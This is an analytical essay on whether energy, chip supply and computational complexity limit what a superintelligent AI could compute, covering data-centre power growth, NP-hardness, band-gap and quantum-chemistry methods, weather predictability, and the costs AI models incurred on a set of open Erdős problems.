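Stiefel and Coggan defend their starting point by arguing that a car is nothing like an ox, but both do the same work to pull a cart a given distance. Physics fixes that work, but the number of operations needed to solve a problem depends on the method, as the fast Fourier transform showed. Simulating an ox cell by cell would take a supercomputer years, and the electricity it used would not be a sound basis for estimating how much fuel a car needs to pull the cart.

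They expect this objection and agree that a machine need not copy a brain's exact structure. They think leaving out the biological detail might save a factor of a thousand, but the same amount of computation would remain. They also rule out clever programs as "neither robust, flexible nor adaptable", and they don't count success in limited domains such as chess or writing. They correctly point out that single neurons perform complicated computations, but this doesn't show that proving a theorem or designing a flood barrier requires all of that complexity, and they offer no measurement that does.

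Evidence from 2025 and 2026 counts strongly against the premise. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts. On Stiefel and Coggan's figures, that would simulate about one six-thousandth of a human brain at natural speed. Yet only part of that electricity supplied AI systems, and these served very many people at once, writing programs and doing office tasks of the kind in the GDPval benchmark. The IEA adds that a simple text query typically takes less electricity than a television uses over the same time, although reasoning, video and multi-step tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times more. By contrast, the Blue Brain figures scaled up to a human brain give 21.6 gigawatt-hours for one second of thought, about 2,600 times the energy of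 the whole billion-token chain run on its own.

None of these systems outperforms the best humans at nearly everything, so their energy use can't prove that a superintelligent system would need little energy. Stiefel and Coggan could also reply that current systems lack true intelligence. But a coastal authority needs a reliable projection, whether or not the system that produces it is truly intelligent, and the energy needed for this kind of work clearly isn't determined by the energy needed to simulate neurons.

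### Does it have to match eight billion people?

The population term is easier to judge with a more moderate figure for a single mind. Spread over thirty years, Forethought's 10<sup>24</sup> operations for a lifetime's learning come to about 10<sup>15</sup> a second, which agrees with the estimate that one AI chip performs about as many operations a second as a brain. An H100 does this on 700 watts. Keeping Stiefel and Coggan's margin of three gives very different totals:

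| Power per mind | Number of people to match | Total power |
|---|---|---|
| detailed simulation (Stiefel and Coggan) | 8 billion | 7.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> watts |
| detailed simulation (Stiefel and Coggan) | 1 | 9.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> watts |
| 700 watts | 8 billion | 17 terawatts |
| 700 watts | 1 million | 2.1 gigawatts |
| 700 watts | 1 | 2.1 kilowatts |

Seventeen terawatts is out of reach for now. According to Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026), the world used 28,600 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of about 3.3 terawatts. If chips became 207 times as efficient, the same computation would need about 80 gigawatts, roughly one and a half times what data centres used in 2025.

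Stiefel and Coggan are right that groups solve problems that individuals can't, but they concede that ten people working together don't produce ten times the output of one. They used the world's population as a rough stand-in instead of calculating a factor. Those eight billion brains are mostly occupied with seeing, moving and daily life, and many people work out the same things separately. A system that matched a million capable researchers could be extremely useful, and on these figures it would need about as much power as the two largest AI sites now running. The 700 watts is itself a guess that could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction.

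### What one gigawatt can compute in a year

Suppose a site draws one gigawatt from the grid. If cooling and power conversion add 25 percent to the computers' power use, near the lower end of Sharma's range, the computers get 800 megawatts. Nvidia lists 40,000 of its Rubin chips for a 100-megawatt site, so the one-gigawatt site could hold 320,000. Each chip performs at most 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> 16-bit operations a second, so together they perform at most 1.28 × 10<sup>21</sup>.

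Real programs fall well short of the peak, and chips also stand idle between jobs or during repairs. Assume that the site averages 40 percent of its peak over the year. It would then perform

$$1.28 \times 10^{21} \times 0.4 \times 3.15 \times 10^{7}\ \text{s} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{28}$$

operations, or about half a trillion per joule at full power. Nvidia doesn't state whether its 100 megawatts already include cooling. If they do, the total is a quarter higher.

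Numerical precision affects the year's total more than cooling does. With 8-bit numbers, the same chips could perform about 7 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations in the year. With the 64-bit numbers common in scientific work, they run at less than a hundredth of the 16-bit rate and could perform only about 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The barrier ensemble needs 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so it would still take less than three days. If reading from memory didn't slow it down, a model that needs 10<sup>12</sup> operations per token could write about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> tokens in the year, about as many as 200 million people would produce by talking without a break.

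### How fast the power arrives

Sites of this size now exist. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that in November 2026 the computing equipment could draw 1,037 megawatts at Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site, 946 at Colossus 2 and 824 at OpenAI's Abilene site. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the power of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A companion analysis by Epoch AI found that the largest site's computing capacity has doubled every seven months. Together these rates imply that computation per watt at the record sites doubles about every 23 months.

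Finishing the barrier ensemble in 2.8 hours would take 1.7 gigawatts at El Capitan's efficiency, more than any of these sites can draw. On New Carlisle's supply it would take about four and a half hours, so the shortage of power would cost the authority less than two hours. (This assumes that somebody had filled the site with chips suited to the job.)

Jobs that need entirely new sites can face much longer waits. The IEA expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about twice as much as in 2025, which would raise their share of world electricity demand from 1.5 percent to about 3 percent. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026* rounds the 2030 figure up to 1,000 terawatt-hours and tracks 93 purpose-built AI sites. The capacity of these sites grew tenfold in two years to 17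 gigawatts and should reach about 50 gigawatts when they are complete. TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı* reports that, by the agency's figures, data centres of all kinds now total 120 gigawatts and are expected to add another 120 by the end of the decade.

A company can have a data centre running in two to three years, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, while power plants and transmission lines usually take longer. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, memory and chip packaging among the bottlenecks, on a timeline that runs to six years. The energy analyst Amory Lovins wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (2025) that turbine manufacturers had already sold their output for more than six years ahead. Turbine orders then rose by another 70 percent in 2025.

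Like electricity, the fast memory that sits beside AI chips is in short supply. The memory shortage began in the winter of 2025–26, and the IEA expects it to last at least until the end of 2027. A developer with a grid connection may therefore still have to wait for chips.

Many of the projects in the queues for grid connections will never be built. Infobae, citing IEA figures, reports that more than 2,500 gigawatts of power plants, storage and large consumers are waiting for connections worldwide. *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (Walton, 2026) puts the requests in Texas alone at 474 gigawatts, about five times the highest demand the state's grid has ever met. Developers often ask for more connections than they need, and the head of the state's utility commission said in June that much of the load would never come.

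In Texas, the queue for grid connections stopped completely for large data centres. On 3 August 2026 the governor ordered an audit of data-centre projects. In response, ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, suspended its first group study of large users the same day, along with approvals for data centres of 75 megawatts or more to start drawing power. In September the governor also halted environmental permits. According to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, the permits resumed on 16 November, but no public notice had lifted the grid pause by 28 November. In the meantime ERCOT sorted the queue, placing 204 projects with 66.4 gigawatts in its top tier and excluding 373 projects with 302.2 gigawatts from the study. This may eventually speed up the serious projects, but it doesn't help a developer who had planned to start drawing power in September. Loudoun County in Virginia, part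 of the world's largest cluster of data centres, also voted in September to pause new applications, according to a headline carried with DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

### Getting results without waiting for construction

Efficiency gains can be much faster than construction. The IEA finds that energy per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, while Lovins puts the improvement at about fourfold a year. Better chips can't explain most of this. Nvidia's Rubin site performs 1.6 trillion 16-bit operations per joule at its peak, only slightly more than the 1.4 trillion of an H100 chip from 2022. However, the site's figure also includes the energy used by the equipment around the chips. Less precise arithmetic, faster memory and better software account for much of the progress. Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports 30 times the throughput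 per megawatt of the previous generation on programming tasks, but this is the seller's own measurement on a favourable kind of work.

A tenfold gain every year would reach the 207-fold ceiling for CMOS chips in less than two and a half years, so if such gains continued for long, most would have to come from software. Meanwhile, total electricity use at AI-focused data centres grew by half in 2025 because more people used the systems and gave them harder tasks. An authority with one fixed question still benefits from the falling cost per task, unless other customers outbid it for the machines.

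Developers can also generate electricity on site. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas generation to supply data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Its satellite survey found that about a fifth of the American projects had started clearing land or building. But a site without a grid connection needs generating capacity 30 to 70 percent above its demand, to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in load, and developers have to compete for scarce turbines. The agency doubts that on-site generation is always faster. Lovins proposes putting data centres beside underused gas plants that already have grid connections, and supplying most of their energy from new solar and wind farms. Owners who agree to cut their demand when the grid is strained can sometimes connect sooner.

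The fastest way to add computing capacity is to reassign machines that are already running. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 data centre and Anthropic as its user, so large sites do get reassigned from one company's work to another's. A job of 10<sup>28</sup> operations would occupy the one-gigawatt site for about seven and a half months. Ten such sites could finish it in 23 days, if the work can be split efficiently among them and the owners agree to interrupt their other customers. A second site whose construction began on the same day as the job would open two or three years later, long after the first site had finished the job alone.

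Reassignment is limited to machines that already exist. If all 17 gigawatts at the IEA's 93 sites powered chips as efficient as Rubin, they could perform about 2.7 × 10<sup>29</sup> 16-bit operations a year. A job of 10<sup>30</sup> operations would take them nearly four years even if they did no other work, so new construction or a method that needs fewer operations would produce the answer significantly sooner.

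## Problems whose cost outgrows any machine, and ways round them

Some problems would remain out of reach however many data centres were built, because the number of steps needed to solve them grows far faster than their size. Computer scientists therefore compare algorithms by how the number of steps grows with *N*, the size of the problem, such as the number of stops on a delivery route or electrons in a molecule. Growth is polynomial if the number of steps increases no faster than some fixed power of *N*, such as *N*<sup>3</sup>, and exponential if *N* appears in the exponent, as in 2<sup>*N*</sup>.

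Suppose a machine can just finish a problem of size 100 in the time available:

| Steps needed | Largest size for a machine 1,000 times as fast | Cost of size 200 compared with size 100 |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | 100,000 | 2 times |
| *N*<sup>2</sup> | 3,162 | 4 times |
| *N*<sup>3</sup> | 1,000 | 8 times |
| *N*<sup>7</sup> | 268 | 128 times |
| 2<sup>*N*</sup> | 109 | 10<sup>30</sup> times |

Faster hardware barely helps with the exponential problem. Even a machine a million times as fast could only solve a problem of size 119. Encryption relies on this kind of growth. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible values. If testing each one took a single operation, a one-gigawatt site performing 1.6 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations a year would need about 21 billion years to test them all. Polynomial growth can also make large problems impractical. If the number of operations grows as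 *N*<sup>7</sup>, a problem ten times as large takes ten million times as many.

### Worst cases and typical cases

The travelling-salesman problem is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns home. Checking that a proposed route is shorter than 10,000 kilometres only requires adding up its legs, but finding such a route may take a very long search. Yes-or-no problems like this, whose "yes" answers a computer can check in polynomial time, make up the class NP. The travelling-salesman problem is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial method for solving it would provide polynomial methods for everything in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial method for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe that none exists, though this remains unproven.

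NP-hardness concerns the worst case. A polynomial-time method would have to work for every possible list of cities, but the lists people care about are often much easier than the hardest ones. *Complexity no Bar to AI* reports that programs have found the best tour of 85,900 cities, although the number of possible tours has more than 386,000 digits. By 2007, researchers had also found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474 percent longer than the shortest possible one. Another program solved a planning problem with nearly a million possible actions in 14.5 seconds, not counting the time to translate the problem into logical form.

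### What the complexity argument shows

Walsh argues that complexity limits even superhuman systems. Computers that improve exponentially can't keep up with a problem if the computation it requires grows faster than exponentially, and no improvement makes an undecidable problem decidable. No program can answer every case of an undecidable problem correctly. The classic example is determining whether a given program will ever stop running. Walsh concedes that much of complexity theory is about worst cases, and that AI often uses heuristics, which usually work but aren't guaranteed to. But he adds that heuristics also have fundamental limits.

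Theorems on approximation support him there. One hard problem is to find the largest group of people in a network who all know one another. Unless NP-hard problems have polynomial methods, no polynomial method can guarantee to find a group even a hundredth as large as the largest. Route planning is easier to approximate. If a detour through a third city is never shorter than going direct, a polynomial method can guarantee a tour at most 50 percent longer than the shortest. These guarantees concern worst cases, so they show that no system can be good at everything, but not that any task people want done is among the hopeless ones.

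Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that a system doesn't have to decide undecidable problems to count as superintelligent, and that there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. This answers the point about undecidability well. He also suggests avoiding most other limits by using quantum computers or "hypercomputation", hypothetical machines that could do what no ordinary computer can. This is much less convincing, because nobody knows how to build a hypercomputer or has found a quantum algorithm that solves NP-hard problems in polynomial time.

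The two also disagree about diminishing returns. Walsh points out that if each improvement to a system is half as large as the last, the system never gets beyond doubling its intelligence. Yampolskiy answers that shrinking gains can still add up without limit, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + .... Both are right about the mathematics, but Yampolskiy's series grows so slowly that a system whose gains followed it could improve forever and still make its users wait a very long time for large gains. The sum takes 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 272 million to pass 20.

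Gwern argues in his essay that complexity would make AI unimportant only if the tasks that matter were hard in the complexity theorists' sense, so that the best system could solve only slightly larger cases than its rivals. Solving those larger cases would also have to bring only slightly larger rewards, which never accumulated. He thinks each of these assumptions is doubtful or false.

Besides approximating, people often get round a hard problem by changing it. A warehouse robot that navigates badly can follow barcodes on the floor. A spy who wants to read an encrypted message can steal the key, or break into a computer that holds the message unencrypted, instead of testing 10<sup>38</sup> keys. Small advantages can also bring large rewards. In Gwern's example, a chess program rated 3358 would win about 94 percent of single games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of 2882, but about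 99.8 percent of five-game matches.

The essay shows that complexity theorems alone reveal little about how useful an AI system would be, but not that a good approximation exists for any particular problem. The chess example also depends on having an opponent. A shipping company gains a lot from planning routes 2 percent better than its competitors, but the coastal authority has no competitor. A projection slightly better than anyone else's is worth little to the authority if it is still too poor to set the height of the barrier. We therefore have to judge each problem separately to know whether complexity will delay its answer.

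### Predicting a band gap

Materials physics is a good test, because physicists have known the governing equation since 1926 and still can't solve it exactly for most materials. Electrons in a semiconductor cannot have energies in a certain range, called the band gap. Its width determines the colour of an LED and which part of sunlight a solar cell can absorb. Suppose someone asks a superintelligent system to predict the band gap of any new material to within 1 percent.

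The Schrödinger equation determines the answer. But its solution, the wavefunction, has to assign a number to every arrangement of the electrons, because each electron repels all the others. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom from a salt crystal have 28 electrons between them. On a coarse grid of 10 points in each direction, each electron has 1,000 possible positions, so the wavefunction consists of 1,000<sup>28</sup>, or 10<sup>84</sup>, numbers. The observable universe contains about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. A grid twice as fine in each direction would need about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> times as many numbers.

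Physicists therefore solve easier problems. Density functional theory (DFT) replaces the wavefunction with the density of electrons at each point, which takes only 1,000 numbers on the same grid. Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, explain that this is exact in principle, but that nobody knows the formula for the term that accounts for the electrons' quantum interactions. Users must choose from hundreds of approximations. The computation required for standard DFT grows as *N*<sup>3</sup>. A more elaborate method called GW calculates how the surrounding electrons weaken the repulsion between any two of them, and the computation it requires grows as *N*<sup>4</sup>.

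Invented but plausible timings illustrate the effect of the extra power of *N*. Suppose that for 100 electrons DFT takes a minute and GW takes 100 minutes. For 1,000 electrons, DFT would take 17 hours and GW 1.9 years. For 10,000 electrons, DFT would take 1.9 years and GW 19,000 years. A machine a thousand times as fast would still need 19 years for that GW calculation.

Großmann, Thieme and colleagues (2025), in *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory*, measured how much accuracy the extra work brings. For the 94 materials on which every method gave a result, the average differences from the measured band gaps were:

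| Method | Average error (electronvolts) |
|---|---|
| HSE06, a popular version of DFT | 0.82 |
| mBJ, a version of DFT that does well on band gaps | 0.58 |
| Simplest GW | 0.46 |
| GW with a fuller treatment of how electrons respond | 0.31 |
| The same, repeated until the result stops changing | 0.60 |
| The same, with further corrections | 0.30 |

Silicon's band gap is about 1.1 electronvolts, so an error of even 0.3 electronvolts is large. The best methods were still off by about 20 percent on average. More computation didn't always help. Repeating the calculation until it settled made gaps about 15 percent too large before the team added the corrections. The whole project used several million processor hours. The method that needed the most computation gave results for only 101 of the 171 materials small enough to try, none with more than six atoms in its repeating unit.

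Some of the remaining error may be in the measurements. Großmann and colleagues found their best calculations accurate enough to cast doubt on certain experimental values. Real samples also contain impurities, and their band gaps change with temperature. If the system doesn't know what is in a sample, even an exact solution for the pure crystal can give the wrong band gap for that sample.

Current methods therefore can't guarantee 1 percent accuracy, however long they run. A superintelligent system might find a much better approximation, but nobody can calculate in advance how good it would be. Most users don't need the guarantee. A company looking for a new solar-cell material can use a fast method to reject 90 percent of its candidates, apply a slower, more accurate one to the rest, and then make the few that remain. Errors of 20 percent do limited harm in such a search, because the company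 bases its final choice on laboratory tests.

### The seventh power and quantum computers

Many chemists treat a method called CCSD(T) as the gold standard for calculations on molecules. According to Gundlach, Sharkey and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry?*, its computing time grows as the seventh power of the molecule's size, so doubling the size multiplies the time by 2<sup>7</sup>, or 128. If a calculation takes an hour for one molecule, it takes more than five days for a molecule twice as large and nearly two years for one four times as large.

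Quantum computers could shorten such calculations because they can represent the joint state of many electrons without storing each number separately. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the main quantum method takes time that grows as *N*<sup>3</sup>, where *N* is the number of mathematical functions that describe where the electrons can be. They also estimate that quantum hardware is about 10<sup>13</sup> times slower than ordinary hardware of the same price. Ignoring other constants, the quantum method is then faster than CCSD(T), whose time grows as *N*<sup>7</sup>, only when *N*<sup>7</sup>/*N*<sup>3</sup> exceeds 10<sup>13</sup>, at an *N* of about 1,800. It is faster than an exact classical calculation, whose time grows as 4<sup>*N*</sup>, from an *N* of about 29. Allowing for expected progress in hardware, they forecast that quantum computers will overtake exact calculations in 2032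 and CCSD(T) in 2036. On the same assumptions, quantum computers would never overtake DFT.

Both kinds of computing keep improving. A standard target for quantum computers is FeMoco, a cluster of iron, molybdenum and sulphur that bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Better algorithms have cut the number of main quantum operations for one model of it from about 10<sup>15</sup> to 3.4 × 10<sup>8</sup>, according to *Efficient algorithms for quantum chemistry on modular quantum processors* (2025). *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits* (2026) estimates that a machine with only 6,808 qubits could run the calculation in 23.6 hours, excluding the work of preparing a good starting state.

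In January 2026, however, *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy and its implications* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported an estimate of the energy of a larger FeMoco model, calculated on ordinary computers. The electrons in the cluster can arrange themselves in at least 78,750 ways. Zhai and colleagues realised that each low-energy state was fairly simple by itself, so the hard part was ranking a great many of them. Their estimate has an uncertainty of about 1 kilocalorie per mole, the accuracy chemists usually want. They had to extrapolate to reach that accuracy, though, and their lowest strictly guaranteed upper bound on the energy is 8.76 kilocalories per mole above the estimate.

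In *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry*, Koh, Gratsea and colleagues (2026) compared the costs of quantum and classical calculations for seven difficult systems. Even if an hour on a large quantum computer cost only 7,000 dollars, ordinary processors would be cheaper for six of them. The result for the seventh, FeMoco, depends on the classical method and the extrapolation used. For one ruthenium catalyst, they estimate that a quantum computer would need 4.8 days. The classical calculation took about 30 days of work for a single processor core, so seven cores dividing the work perfectly would finish sooner than the quantum computer.

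Solid materials look even harder for quantum computers. Chen, Sun and Chan (2026), in *Quasiparticle quantum simulation of materials with the Bethe-Salpeter equation*, find that simulating every electron in a realistic model of about a thousand atoms would take many orders of magnitude more operations than they expect even mature quantum computers to manage. Using the approximations behind GW reduces that number by a factor of one million to ten million. *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?* (2022) found no evidence of an exponential advantage across chemistry in general. Quantum computers will probably be most useful for small molecules whose electrons interact strongly. To calculate a band gap, a superintelligent system with a quantum computer would still have to choose an approximation.

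### Chaos and the weather horizon

Weather forecasts run into a limit that has more to do with measurement than with computing. The atmosphere is chaotic, which means that small errors grow roughly as e<sup>λt</sup>, where λ is the growth rate and *t* is time. A forecast stays useful for about

$$t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\left(\frac{\Delta}{\delta}\right)$$

where δ is the error in the initial measurements and Δ is the largest error the user can accept. Measuring a thousand times more precisely divides δ by 1,000, which adds ln(1,000)/λ, or 6.9/λ, to the useful time. Errors double every ln(2)/λ, so the gain is about ten doubling times, however good the measurements already were. If errors double every two days, a thousandfold better measurement extends the forecast by 20 days.

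In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz made the stronger claim that forecasts could not extend beyond a fixed horizon unless measurements were perfect. Errors grow faster in small eddies than in large ones, and they spread from each size of eddy to the next larger size. In the usual theory of turbulence, halving the size of the eddies multiplies the time an error takes to double in scale by 0.63. If the last doubling takes five days, the ones before it take 3.1 days, 2 days, 1.3 days and so on, and even an infinite number of them adds up to only 13.5 days. Measuring ever smaller eddies therefore extends the forecast by less and less. Lorenz estimated that forecasters could predict individual clouds about an hour ahead, ordinary weather systems a few days ahead and the largest patterns a few weeks ahead.

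Lorenz's claim depends on how much of the air's energy is in small eddies. If they are weak enough, the steps don't get shorter and the horizon disappears. Detailed simulations give a result close to his. *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) found that cutting today's measurement errors tenfold would extend forecasts of day-to-day weather by up to five days.

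AI weather models, which learn from decades of past weather, have provided a new test of how far ahead weather can be predicted. In *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (2025), Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting conditions of Google DeepMind's GraphCast until its forecasts matched what later happened as closely as possible. This cut the average error at ten days by 86 percent, and the forecasts kept some skill for more than 30 days. But Vonich and Hakim chose the starting conditions with hindsight, which no forecaster has. When they gave the same conditions to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, its errors fell by at most 21 percent, so a large part of the adjustment had compensated for GraphCast's own faults.

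Selz and Craig (2023) had already found that Pangu-Weather doesn't reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors. A model without that growth can't be used to refute Lorenz's argument, which depends on it. The results suggest that better starting conditions could improve forecasts more than many people assumed, but they don't yet overturn the limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast.

A superintelligent system therefore couldn't tell the coastal authority whether a storm will strike on a particular day in 2070. But the authority only needs to know how often severe storms will come, and an ensemble of many possible weather sequences can estimate this without predicting any one of them correctly.

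### Processes that may have no shortcut

Chaos is different from computational irreducibility, the name the physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram gives to his claim that the outcome of some processes can't be found with much less work than following every step. For example, repeatedly doubling a number between 0 and 1 and dropping the whole-number part is chaotic, because any error in the first number doubles at every step. But multiplying the first number by 2<sup>1000</sup> and dropping the whole-number part once gives the result of a thousand steps. An irreducible process has no such shortcut, so one would have to wait for the answer even after measuring the starting state perfectly.

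Wolfram's main examples are rows of black and white cells. A simple rule sets each cell's next colour from its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Matthew Cook proved that one of these rules, Rule 110, can carry out any computation if it starts from a suitable pattern, and Neary and Woods later proved that it can do so fairly efficiently. A theorem from 1965 shows that some computations need a very large number of steps. Together, these results mean that no method can skip nearly all of Rule 110's steps for every starting pattern. A method could still skip nine-tenths of them, or work very well for most patterns.

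Even less is certain about Rule 30, which produces patterns that look random. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether finding the *n*th cell in its central column always takes at least about *n* operations. Nobody has proved that the weather or a living cell is irreducible either, although both may be.

Irreducibility also applies only to exact outcomes. In *Computational Irreducibility and the Predictability of Complex Physical Systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004) grouped the cells into blocks and looked for simpler rules that the blocks followed. They found them for many of Wolfram's examples, including Rule 110. In the same way, an engineer can calculate the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. A user who can accept a less detailed answer may therefore have a shortcut, even when an exact prediction requires the full computation.

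### How much better methods have saved

A better method can sometimes save as much time as decades of progress in chips. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) used operation counts from textbooks and research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, some as far back as the 1940s. About half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14 percent had improved enough to change what people could use them for. For problems with a million data points, 30 percent of the families had improved faster than hardware, and for a billion data points, 43 percent had. The share is higher for larger problems because a better method often lowers the power to which the problem size, *N*, is raised in the operation count, which saves the most time when *N* is large.

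AI systems now find some improvements themselves. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program and automatically tests each version. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 tables of complex numbers, called matrices, with 48 multiplications, where the best general method since 1969 had needed 49. Applied repeatedly to matrices with 4,096 rows, this method would save about 12 percent of the multiplications. AlphaEvolve also sped up one calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models by 23 percent. Total training time fell by only 1 percent, which by Amdahl's law means the calculation had taken about 5 percent of it.

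In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2026) kept training a model while it worked on a single problem. In a contest to write code for AI chips, their system's code ran up to twice as fast as the best earlier entries. A speedup of this size is valuable to anyone running a large data centre, but it doesn't make an exponential problem practical to solve.

### Predicting proteins without folding them

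Protein structure prediction has reduced computation by much more. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, often within milliseconds. A direct simulation calculates the forces on every atom, moves each atom slightly and repeats. Simulating one millisecond in steps of 2.5 femtoseconds takes 400 billion steps, which must run one after another. Even Anton, a supercomputer that D. E. Shaw Research built for such simulations, took months to simulate a millisecond for one small protein.

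AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind published in 2021, predicts a protein's final shape without simulating how it folds, usually within minutes for a protein of ordinary size. It learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over half a century. It also compares the protein with related proteins in other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one during evolution often goes with a change in the other, so the comparison shows which parts lie close together.

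AlphaFold can give a drug designer a protein's final shape almost at once, though it is less reliable for proteins with few known relatives. It doesn't show how quickly a protein folds or how it moves afterwards, so a designer who needs to know the motion may still have to run a simulation or an experiment.

Luise and colleagues apply the same idea to the unknown term in DFT. They trained a neural network, Skala, on about 400,000 energy differences, most of which came from compute-intensive calculations of about CCSD(T) quality. Its error is 2.8 kilocalories per mole on a standard set of tests for molecules made of common elements, lower than that of leading DFT methods that need more computation. That is still well above the 1 kilocalorie per mole chemists want, and the tests don't cover band gaps. But the researchers had to run the compute-intensive calculations only once, and everyone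 who uses Skala afterwards benefits from them while using only as much computation as ordinary DFT.

### What a shortcut needs

A shortcut depends on some structure in the problem, which somebody has to find. Evolution has mostly kept proteins that fold reliably, so their shapes are far more predictable than those of random chains. The low-energy states of FeMoco were also simpler than many chemists had feared. Researchers found the patterns in proteins through a large collection of measurements, and the simplicity of FeMoco through a theoretical insight. AlphaEvolve instead searched among possible programs, which worked because a computer could quickly check each one.

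A superintelligent system would probably recognise structure that people have missed. If measurements were scarce, it could run computationally demanding calculations and learn from the results, as Skala's developers did. This wouldn't help with problems that have no structure to exploit. For example, a well-chosen encryption key is random, so knowing millions of other keys doesn't help anyone guess it.

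The flood-barrier projection is a far more promising case. The same physical laws apply to every storm, and scientists have decades of detailed weather records. Neural networks trained on these records and on simulations can already replace some climate simulations with much less computation. But there are no records of the climate of 2070, so the authority would still need theory, or a simulation it trusts, to judge whether a shortcut learned from past weather will work in a warmer world.

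## What hard problems have cost AI systems so far

Mathematics is the easiest field in which to measure the resources AI systems use on hard problems and whether they succeed. A computer can check a proof of an open problem once somebody has found it, whereas nobody can yet compare a projection for 2070 with the right answer. The author writes the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and a small program called the kernel confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

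### Sixty-eight problems at 300 dollars each

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed more than a thousand problems. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps a catalogue of them, which listed 652 as unsolved in August 2026. Bloom chose 68 that he considered especially interesting and difficult. A person who solved any one of them would be able to publish the solution in a high-level journal. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports how five AI models did on these 68 problems. Each model got one attempt per problem. The attempt ended when the model had proved or disproved the conjecture in Lean, spent 300 dollars or worked for 72 hours. The models had no internet access or human help, but they could run programs and search 476,000 mathematics papers.

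A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, one in 15 hours for $218 and the other in 16 hours for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom divide $300 per attempt by Astra's 3 percent success rate to estimate a cost of about $10,000 per solved problem, nearly all of it spent on failed attempts.

Astra spent more than the limit because OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, and the software counted its spending at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which are about half as high. Failed attempts therefore ran until they had spent between 545 and 572 dollars. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of the run at roughly 20,000 dollars, but these figures imply about 37,000. The extra spending also produced a third solution, at 405 dollars, which Adamczewski and Bloom left out of the score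 because it cost more than 300. With that solution and all the spending included, the run cost about 12,000 dollars per solved problem, so the pricing mistake makes little difference to the estimate.

The third solution was to the oldest of the problems, which Erdős posed in 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections add up to the same total. The powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) have this property, and the largest of the first *n* powers is half of 2<sup>*n*</sup>. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in any such set of *n* numbers is at least some fixed fraction of 2<sup>*n*</sup>. Astra disproved this by showing that the fraction can be as small as one likes if *n* is large enough.

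The time limit hardly mattered. Astra spent about $15 an hour, so an attempt would reach $300 after about 20 hours, and even the attempts that overspent would have lasted only about 37 hours. The attempts stopped because they ran out of money, though more money might not have produced a proof.

### What further attempts added

Epoch AI also tried the same problems again with Astra, with larger budgets and variations in the software around the model. These were the results across all attempts, including the first run:

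| Problem | Solved in | Cost of each solution (dollars) | Working time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 attempts | 405 and 1,384 | 27 and 84 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | 47 to 271 | 5 to 19 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | 154 to 249 | 8 to 17 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | 363 | 20 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | 617 | 41 |

The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, or at least $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. The first run solved three of them for about $37,000. The later attempts cost about $183,000 and solved only two more, problems 548 and 571, at more than $90,000 each.

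The 14 successful attempts cost about 4,600 dollars, or 2 percent of the total spending. Most of the rest went on 172 failed attempts at 56 problems that Astra never solved. If Epoch AI had known in advance which five problems Astra could solve, it might have gotten all five solutions for about 1,600 dollars.

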